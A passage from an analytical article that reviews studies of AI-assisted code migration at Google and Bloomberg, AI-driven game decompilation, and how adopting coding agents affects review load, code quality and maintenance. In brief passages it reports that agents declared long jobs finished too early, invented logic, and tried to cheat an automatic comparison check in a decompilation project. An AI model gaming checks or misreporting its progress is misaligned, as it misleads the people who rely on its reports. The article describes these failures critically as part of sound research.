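Two of the 39 migrations accounted for half of the characters changed. Both needed a slow release, during which the code's owners watched for side effects in other teams' systems without help from the automated system.

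Google used the same toolkit for other migrations. In one, it moved 5,359 test files from JUnit3, an old library for testing Java programs, to JUnit4 in three months. Google committed about 87% of the AI-written code unchanged. Review was the bottleneck, so the team limited the number of new changes each week to avoid overwhelming the reviewers. A passing result is less reassuring in this migration because the tests themselves were rewritten, and a rewritten test that no longer checks anything still passes.

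In another migration, from the Joda time library to Java's standard one, team leads estimated a saving of 89% on small groups of connected files, but the large groups were unfinished. The standard library lacks Joda's type for an interval between two moments, so developers had to choose a substitute and change the logic around it.

Nikolov and colleagues left open whether the migrations would affect code quality in the long run.

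### What Google has reported since

Christopher, Crossan and colleagues (2025) analyse almost 40,000 commits that prepared Google's software to run on Arm processors as well as x86 ones in *Instruction Set Migration at Warehouse Scale*. Google automated many of the steps, and the researchers argue that AI can play a major role in such work. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) describes a related task, making existing code run faster without changing what it does. Google has deployed over 6,400 such commits and reports a production success rate above 99.5%, which would mean at most about 30 failures.

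The most ambitious migration moves machine-learning models from TensorFlow to JAX, two of Google's programming frameworks. Nikolov, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-agent AI System for Deep Learning Model Migration from TensorFlow*, report that their system did this 6.4 to 8 times as fast as migrating by hand. Single agents had lost track of long jobs or reported them finished too early. In the new system, one agent plans the migration using a list of dependencies from Kythe, another hands out the steps in small groups, and a third writes, builds and tests the code.

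Some differences between the frameworks cause no error message. Both have a standard operation that rescales numbers and adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. The default constant is 0.001 in TensorFlow and 0.00001 in Flax, the JAX library Google uses. A translation that relies on the default runs normally but gives slightly different results.

To catch such differences, the system searches for the input on which the old and new versions of a component disagree most. Rogers and Ranganathan (2026), in *Pioneering AI-assisted code migration*, say this mathematically verifies that the two are equivalent, which slightly overstates the result. If the largest difference found is tiny, that is strong evidence of equivalence but not proof, because the search method, gradient ascent, can stop at an input where the versions disagree more than at nearby inputs but less than they do elsewhere.

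The reported speed-up also depends on the baseline. Google's engineers compare the system with manual work on complex YouTube models. Sundar Pichai said one migration went six times faster than would have been possible a year earlier, when AI tools already existed, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). Semafor adds that outsiders can hardly check such claims.

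### Two migrations at Bloomberg

Ziftci and colleagues count only changes that went into the code, while *Hybrid LLM–Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg* (Corchero, Williams and colleagues, 2026) also includes those that didn't. Bloomberg, the financial data company, ran two large migrations from January 2026 and checked in June what had happened to the pull requests.

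One migration moved C++ projects from an in-house build system (software that turns source files into a finished program) to the widely used CMake. The model listed the contents of the old build file in a fixed format, and ordinary templates, rather than the model, generated the new one from that list. The pipeline then built the project and ran its tests before opening a pull request.

The other migration changed how Python programs declare the packages they depend on. These programs varied so much that the model had to edit the files itself, and the pipeline could run only basic checks, such as whether a program still displayed its help text. A package's name can differ from the name used to import it. For example, a program that imports `PIL` needs a package called `pillow`. If the pipeline named the wrong package, the program could pass every check and fail only when its owners ran it.

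| | C++ build system | Python packaging |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 2,039 | 294 |
| Merged | 34.2% | 10.5% |
| Rejected | 8.1% | 21.8% |
| No decision | 57.7% | 67.7% |

Of the pull requests that got a decision, teams merged 81% in the C++ migration and 33% in the Python one. Corchero and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the checks, since C++ owners received a change that already worked, while Python owners had to deploy the change to find out whether it worked. This explanation is reasonable, but the C++ projects were also more alike, their migration started earlier, and an engineer helped part-time with the reviews.

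Some rejected changes were still useful. Owners rejected the Python change in 51 repositories but later did the migration themselves in 34 of them, and in 14 of those they reused most of the generated code.

The source code also doesn't show which scripts still run or which package versions each group of servers uses, so the pipeline for the Python migration took these facts from production logs. Corchero and colleagues consider the logs essential, though they didn't test the pipeline without them.

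By the team's estimates, a manual migration takes one to two working days, so the 729 merged changes replaced about 1,400 days of work. This doesn't subtract the time that people spent on building the pipelines or reviewing the changes. Automation pays off only if

N × (h − r) > F

where N is the number of repositories, h the days a manual migration takes, r the days the owners spend on checking a generated one, and F the days it takes to build the pipeline. If h is 2, r is 0.5 and F is 30, the company needs more than 20 repositories to come out ahead. These values are invented, but Bloomberg did decide against special templates for groups of about 20 repositories or fewer. For a single change such as the payment retry, N is 1. The savings from migrations therefore say little about everyday work on an old system.

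### Rebuilding games from finished programs

A game's publisher normally sells only the compiled program, a file of machine instructions. Hobbyists rebuild the source code from it, for example to run an old game on new devices. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* explains that in a matching decompilation, the new source code must produce a program byte-for-byte identical to the original when built with the original compiler and settings. An agent can run this check as often as needed without a person to grade the result. *Matching Decompilation as a Verifier-Guided Task for Human-Centered Coding Agents* describes a harness that also shows where the first difference is and accepts a change only if the match improves.

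Reverse engineering a game of moderate size used to take volunteers years. On October 15, 2026, decomp.dev, a site that tracked their progress, announced that it would close because AI had broken the community side of the work, as Koebler (2026) reports in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*. But the speed of recent projects is partly due to earlier human work. According to TechSpot, many build on five or six years of volunteers' efforts, and AI is largely finishing the final part.

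*500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes a project without this check, in which three agents rebuilt a 2009 shooter in C++ while a fourth reviewed their work. After a month they had covered about 80% of the game, and it started, displayed its menu and loaded maps. The code was very readable but wrong, because the agents had invented some logic and left out other parts. They had also replaced simple memory reads with much slower lookups.

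The reviewing agent could have compared the code with the original. But the project also aimed to modernise the game, so a deviation wasn't necessarily a mistake, and the reviewer accepted the reasons the other agents gave in their comments. Heumann concludes that the team had never defined "correct". The team postponed the modernisation and introduced an automatic comparison with the original.

The agents at first tried to cheat this check, according to Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens*. By October, 99% of the game's functions were present and 83% matched the original byte for byte. The rest may or may not be correct, since two versions of a function can behave identically but compile to different bytes.

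Code that produces a match can still be hard to read. The compiler normally discards comments and the names of local variables, so a function that calls a player's health `health` and one that calls it `a7` can produce the same bytes. In *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude* (Willison, 2025), the hobbyist Chris Lewis says that a good match should also look like something a developer of the time would plausibly have written, which people still have to judge. Other projects skip the comparison, and the administrator of decomp.dev complained of "half-baked, barely-functional" versions that others rushed out.

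### Where the old program stops being a guide

TechSpot notes that the same kind of comparison works for a bank's batch jobs, which typically read a file of transactions and write a file of results. Many of these jobs are in COBOL, and a bank could run the old program and its translation side by side and compare the files. Corchero and colleagues cite a study of 100 COBOL programs in which a specialised checker caught errors that a language model's review missed. However, detailed accounts of finished COBOL conversions that count defects after release are hard to find. Size may also be an obstacle. On RepoMod-Bench, which Corchero and colleagues also cite, the pass rate fell from 91.3% for repositories under 10,000 lines to 15.3% for those over 50,000.

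Even a perfect result on recorded data leaves some doubt. If the two versions differ on a share d of all transactions, the chance that N random ones reveal no difference is (1 − d)^N. Setting this to 5% gives

d ≈ 3/N

After 100,000 identical results, the bank can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 100,000 transactions differ. At a million transactions a day, that could still mean about 30 wrong ones a day. The calculation also assumes that the recordings are typical, but a sample from March contains no year-end closing. Likewise, replaying the shop's old payment requests doesn't test what happens when a reply gets lost, unless the test simulates the loss.

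The comparison treats the old program's bugs as correct in the cases it does cover. Sometimes users want those bugs kept. Koebler mentions speedrunners, who try to finish a game as fast as possible and study its code for glitches they can use. A rebuilt game without those glitches would be useless to them. But if the shop's old system rounds sales tax incorrectly, a faithful translation keeps the error, and a version that rounds correctly fails the test. A person has to check whether the accounting system depends on the wrong amounts and decide whether to fix the error.

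The successful projects mostly kept such decisions out of the migration. Bloomberg changed how its programs are built and packaged, not what they do, and Heumann's team put off modernising the game. Google's ID migration added a new ability, but a narrow one that developers could describe in a sentence and test with larger numbers. If the shop wants to let customers split a payment between two cards, developers can still use the old program to check whether ordinary payments work as before, but not to work out what should happen when the first card goes through and the second fails.

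## What happens to review and maintenance after adoption

In a migration, the old program or its tests can check much of the new code. Most everyday changes have no such check, so a colleague has to read them before they enter the codebase. If AI speeds up writing but not reading, either changes wait longer for review or reviewers spend less time on each one. Several large studies have followed companies and open-source projects after they adopted AI, and some measure what happens to code after it is written as well as how much is written.

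### From written code to finished work

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records from Jellyfish, a company whose product tracks the work of engineering teams. The records cover about 700,000 workers at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. Firms adopted AI tools at different times, partly because security and legal approval took longer at some than at others. This let Chen and Stratton compare the change in output at firms that had adopted a tool with the change at firms that had not.

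| | Autocomplete and chat | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% | +23% |
| Tasks and projects finished | No clear change | No clear change |

In the first column, only the rise in commits is distinguishable from chance. All three increases in code output with agents are.

A task counts as finished once its code is in use. For agents, the estimates rule out a rise in finished work of more than 12%, so finished work may have grown about half as much as pull requests, or not at all. Chen and Stratton checked whether larger tasks could have hidden a gain. They used machine learning to predict how long each task would take an engineer and found no change in the average predicted time. Not everyone at an adopting firm uses the tools, which lowers all of these estimates but doesn't explain the gap between code written and work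 finished.

Chen and Stratton attribute the gap to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Suppose developers open 100 pull requests a month and reviewers have time for 110. If developers open 123 with agents, reviewers still get through only 110, so finished work rises by 10% and the backlog grows by 13 pull requests a month. If agents' code also takes 10% longer to review, reviewers can handle only 100, and the firm finishes no more than before.

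Review could well be more of a bottleneck in an old system, where reviewers must check each change against unwritten rules. But these estimates cover whole firms and combine old and new code, so they cannot measure the difference between new and existing projects.

### What remains at release

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found a similar pattern on GitHub in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. They followed more than 100,000 developers and compared each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Commits rose by about 40% with autocomplete, by 140% when developers added agents that they supervise in real time, and by 180% when they also added agents that work alone.

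The gains were much smaller at later stages. With all three kinds of tool, developers produced 17.3 times as many lines of code and 2.5 times as many pull requests, but worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases. The percentage rise in releases was a sixth of the rise in commits.

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If the previous stage's output grows by a factor A and human effort stays the same, this stage's output grows by

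G = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is how strongly the stage depends on what it receives, from 0 to 1, and σ is how easily more input can replace human effort. They estimate σ at 0.25, so ρ is −3. If θ is 0.5, a value chosen for illustration, doubling the code raises the next stage's output by 21%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. But people can move some of their time from writing to reviewing, so the actual limit is less strict than the one in the formula.

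MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that the researchers expect better AI to relieve these bottlenecks. For now, the bottlenecks also affect new projects. The number of new apps has risen sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, and less in Google's Play Store. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined. Either many of the additional apps are poor or users haven't found them yet.

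The developers chose when to adopt, and some may have installed an agent because they were about to start a busy project. Matching them with people who had been equally active over the previous 12 weeks removes only part of this problem. The main estimates also combine work in old and new repositories, so they cannot measure the difference between the two.

### Lasting gains at two companies

Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied the introduction of Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI at Microsoft, where all three work. They used non-users' output to estimate how many pull requests engineers who used either agent in the week of January 5, 2026 would have merged without it. Over the next 115 days, these engineers merged 24% more pull requests than estimated (95% confidence interval 14.5% to 33.7%).

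These engineers could already use Copilot in their editors, so the 24% gain is in addition to any earlier benefit. When the researchers tested a false rollout date of October 2025, they found no effect, as expected. The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference that could be due to chance. Murphy-Hill and colleagues looked for differences between tools, career stages and years at Microsoft, but not between repositories, so their results don't show whether the agents helped more in new projects than in existing ones.

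The other company is the software firm whose technology chief set a target of doubling merged pull requests. Developers there opened an average of 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. He and his colleagues attribute only part of this increase to AI. Their main estimate is that AI had raised an adopter's output by 46%. The average effect over the whole period after adoption ranges from 14% to 42% depending on the statistical method, and the lowest estimates could be due to chance. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the increase. Monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer.

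### Who reads the additional code

Between early 2025 and April 2026, the number of pull requests at the second company grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
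| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of pull requests without any human review rose from 11% to 32% while the total number of pull requests tripled, so the number without review rose roughly ninefold. After adjustment for size, pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than others by the same author in the same month.

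He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change did not rise. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the week after merging an AI-authored pull request, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature. They were busier in general, with no sign that they were mostly repairing what they had just merged. These checks don't capture failures in operation or code that is slowly becoming harder to change, and reviewers who approve without comment are less likely to notice that the code is getting harder to change.

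Some of the change in reviewing may have nothing to do with a team's own agents. In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) followed 669 developers in 103 repositories that had adopted agents and 228 developers in repositories without agent activity. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive in both groups. The developers who worked with agents wrote 77% longer pull request descriptions, tested slightly more and put in as much coding effort as before. This is evidence against the idea that agents make developers careless. But developers in the comparison group could still have used chatbots or autocomplete, so the study doesn't rule out that AI in general is making reviews less detailed. The figures pool all repositories, so they don't show whether the results differ for older ones.

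### The cost to maintainers

Extra review work can fall on a few people. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) examined Microsoft's open-source projects before and after the preview of Copilot in June 2021. It compared projects in the programming languages Copilot officially supported at the time with projects in other languages.

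The least active contributors made 43.5% more commits and opened 17.7% more pull requests. Core contributors, who do most of the work on a project, reviewed 6.5% more code and made 19% fewer commits. Pull requests also needed 2.4% more rework before they met the projects' standards.

Xu and colleagues conclude that reviewing took experienced developers away from their own code, but the extra reviewing may not explain the whole drop in their coding. If each review takes as long as before, 6.5% more reviewing can displace 19% of a person's coding only if that person already spent about three-quarters of their reviewing and coding time on reviews. Either core contributors did spend that much time on reviews, each review began to take longer, or something else also reduced their commits. The researchers also inferred exposure to Copilot from a project's programming language and didn't observe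 who used it.

The pattern fits the experiments in which newcomers gained a lot from AI in unfamiliar code, because those experiments didn't count the time maintainers would need for review. But Xu and colleagues compared people with different levels of earlier activity, so their results can't show whether the burden is heavier in old projects than in new ones.

### Fading speed and lasting complexity with Cursor

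Before the company study, Hao He led *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026), which compared 806 open-source projects that adopted the Cursor editor with 1,380 similar projects that did not. The study dated adoption from the first Cursor configuration file in a project's history, and most adoptions fell between August 2024 and March 2025.

In the first month after adoption, commits rose by 55% and lines added rose several times over. By the third month, neither was clearly above its expected level. The effects on the code lasted longer. On average, automatic checks gave 30% more warnings, and the code's cognitive complexity was 42% higher.

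Much of the increase in warnings and code complexity after projects adopted Cursor came from the projects growing faster. In separate models that account for growth, Cursor had no clear effect on warnings but still raised complexity by about 9%. A larger codebase also gives maintainers more code to look after, even if each line is as good as before.

The paper also estimates how complexity affects later work. In its model, the number of lines added the next month is proportional to complexity raised to the power −0.718, so a 42% rise in complexity would reduce lines added by about 22%. (The paper gives the reduction for a doubling of complexity as 64.5%, but this exponent implies 39%.) To cancel Cursor's whole effect on speed, complexity would have to rise more than fourfold, far more than it did. Added complexity can therefore explain only part of the fading gain. Many developers may also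 have stopped using Cursor after the first weeks, since projects that kept editing their configuration files kept some of the gain.

The evidence on quality is weaker than the evidence on speed. A second statistical method also showed increases in warnings and complexity, but a third showed small decreases that could be chance. The third method is less precise here because it estimates the effect separately for each month's adopters. He and colleagues therefore advise caution about the quality results.

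The gain at Microsoft had lasted almost four months when the study ended. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest that the contrast may arise because the newer agents are better and because they followed the same engineers, whereas a project average can fall as less enthusiastic colleagues start using the tool.

### Agents' code after merging

*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked individual lines of code in 182 open-source projects from May 2025 to May 2026. It recorded whether a later commit changed or removed each line, and whether that commit was a bug fix, a new feature or something else.

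Lines written by agents were about as likely to change as lines written by people. The estimated rate was 11% higher for agents, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 15% lower to 45% higher. However, agents' lines were corrected, mostly to fix bugs, at a 49% higher rate (5% to 112%). After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's. Agents' commits also introduced 14% more security warnings per line, and severe warnings were 51% more common.

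When agents' share of a project's code was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that a commit in the next month was a correction were about 8% higher. For example, a project where 20% of commits are corrections would go to about 21.3%. Commits written by people showed the same increase, so agents weren't fixing all their own mistakes.

These drawbacks are moderate, and a team that writes much more code may gladly accept them. People may have used AI for some of the "human" code, which would hide part of the difference between the two groups, and agents may have worked on tasks that are more prone to bugs, which would exaggerate it. Xia and Miller excluded 17 extremely large projects because their analysis couldn't handle them, so the results leave out some of the codebases where maintenance is likely to be hardest.

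### What the comparisons between repositories show

Only the company study reports the effect of adoption separately for older and newer repositories. Some of the others compare projects or people in ways that are less directly relevant.

| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Company with the doubling target | Repositories created since 2022 and before | Pull requests +44% and +12% |
| Cursor adopters | Months with at least one or at least ten commits | Same pattern as overall, but weaker |
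| 182 projects with agents' code | Six project traits, such as technical debt, number of contributors and review | Only merging without review clearly associated with more later changes to agents' code |
| GitHub developers | Less active and more active developers | Larger gains for less active ones |
| Microsoft engineers | Years at the company | Larger gains for the newest and the longest-serving |

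The 12% gain for older repositories is not statistically distinguishable from zero, but the estimate is imprecise. The reported p-value, above 0.10, implies a 95% confidence interval at least as wide as a 2% loss to a 29% gain. A direct test of the difference between older and newer repositories gave p < 0.01, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, though differences in technology could still explain it.

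Some of the newer repositories were four years old by April 2026, with users and conventions of their own. If those gained as much as the brand-new ones, the benefit of AI lasts beyond a project's first few months. But the number of repositories doubled during the study, so brand-new ones may account for most of the 44%. Splitting the newer group by year would show whether they do. The figures by repository age also cover only the number of pull requests, so it is unclear whether reviews became less thorough in old code, new code or both.

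The Cursor study had data on each project's age and size, but it compared results by activity, programming language and use of AI tools, not by either of these. The median project was about a year and a half old, so the study mostly describes young projects. It cannot measure how the effect differs in old ones.

Xia and Miller tested six project traits, but age wasn't one of them either. For each additional 10 percentage points of pull requests that a project merged without review, later commits changed agents' lines about 6% more often relative to people's. Projects with more technical debt (shortcuts in the code that make later work harder) showed a similar tendency, though it could be chance. Xia and Miller also suggest that weak testing makes things worse, but their estimate is in the opposite direction and could also be chance. Together, the six traits explain only 6% of the variation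 between projects.

### When a new project becomes an existing one

A project that a team started with agents in January is an existing codebase by the following January. If AI made the first version faster to build but harder to change, the team pays back part of the early saving with every later change. Suppose it saves G hours on the first version and would normally spend m hours a month on maintenance. Let d be the share by which the AI-built code takes longer to change, and a the share of time that AI saves on each change. The extra maintenance then uses up the early saving after

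t = G / (m × [(1 + d)(1 − a) − 1]) months

Suppose the first version takes 600 hours instead of 1,000, and maintenance normally takes 50 hours a month. If the code takes 40% longer to change and AI saves 10% of the time on each change, maintenance takes 63 hours a month, and the 400 hours saved are used up after about 31 months. If the code takes only 10% longer to change, AI's help offsets the extra time and the team keeps the initial saving. A prototype that the team throws away after a month needs no later maintenance, however messy its code is.

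Nobody has a good estimate of whether, or by how much, adopting AI tools slows later changes to the code. The Cursor study found a 9% increase in code complexity, but that doesn't show how much longer changes take. *Echoes of AI* found no sign of slower work, but it followed each program through only one later change.

Developers can also end up with more software to maintain, as happened to the developers on GitHub and at the company with the doubling target. Even if each project is as easy to maintain as before, the same people have more projects to look after.

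Agents could also leave a team less familiar with its own code, which would make uplift a misleading measure. An old project could show a large uplift because its developers had become slower at working without AI. Suppose a change takes 10 hours by hand in a codebase that its developers wrote themselves. In a codebase that agents wrote and nobody read closely, the same change might take 16 hours by hand and 11 with AI. A trial in the second codebase would find that AI saves 31% of the time, even though the change takes an hour longer there with AI than it does by hand in the first.

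To detect this, a study would have to compare projects built with AI to projects built without it, and follow both for years. Researchers could randomly assign teams to build similar programs with or without agents, then have developers make the same later changes to all of them, half with AI and half without. The results would fit an equation such as

log T = α + β₁·AI + β₂·Built + β₃·Age + β₄·(Built × Age)

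where T is the time a change takes, AI is 1 if the developer uses AI for it, Built is 1 if agents helped build the project, and Age is the project's age in years. A positive β₄ would mean that projects built with AI become harder to change faster than others do. The time would have to include review and later bug fixes, and the researchers would have to count abandoned projects, since the worst codebases may be the first that teams give up on.

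Companies could learn something sooner from records they already have. For each repository, they could track review time, bug fixes and hours per finished task by months since the first commit. Comparing repositories at the same age, such as one-year-old repositories started in 2022 and in 2025, would separate the effect of age from the effect of starting with AI. But developers also had better tools for maintaining the 2025 repositories, so the records alone could make AI-built code look easier to maintain than it is.
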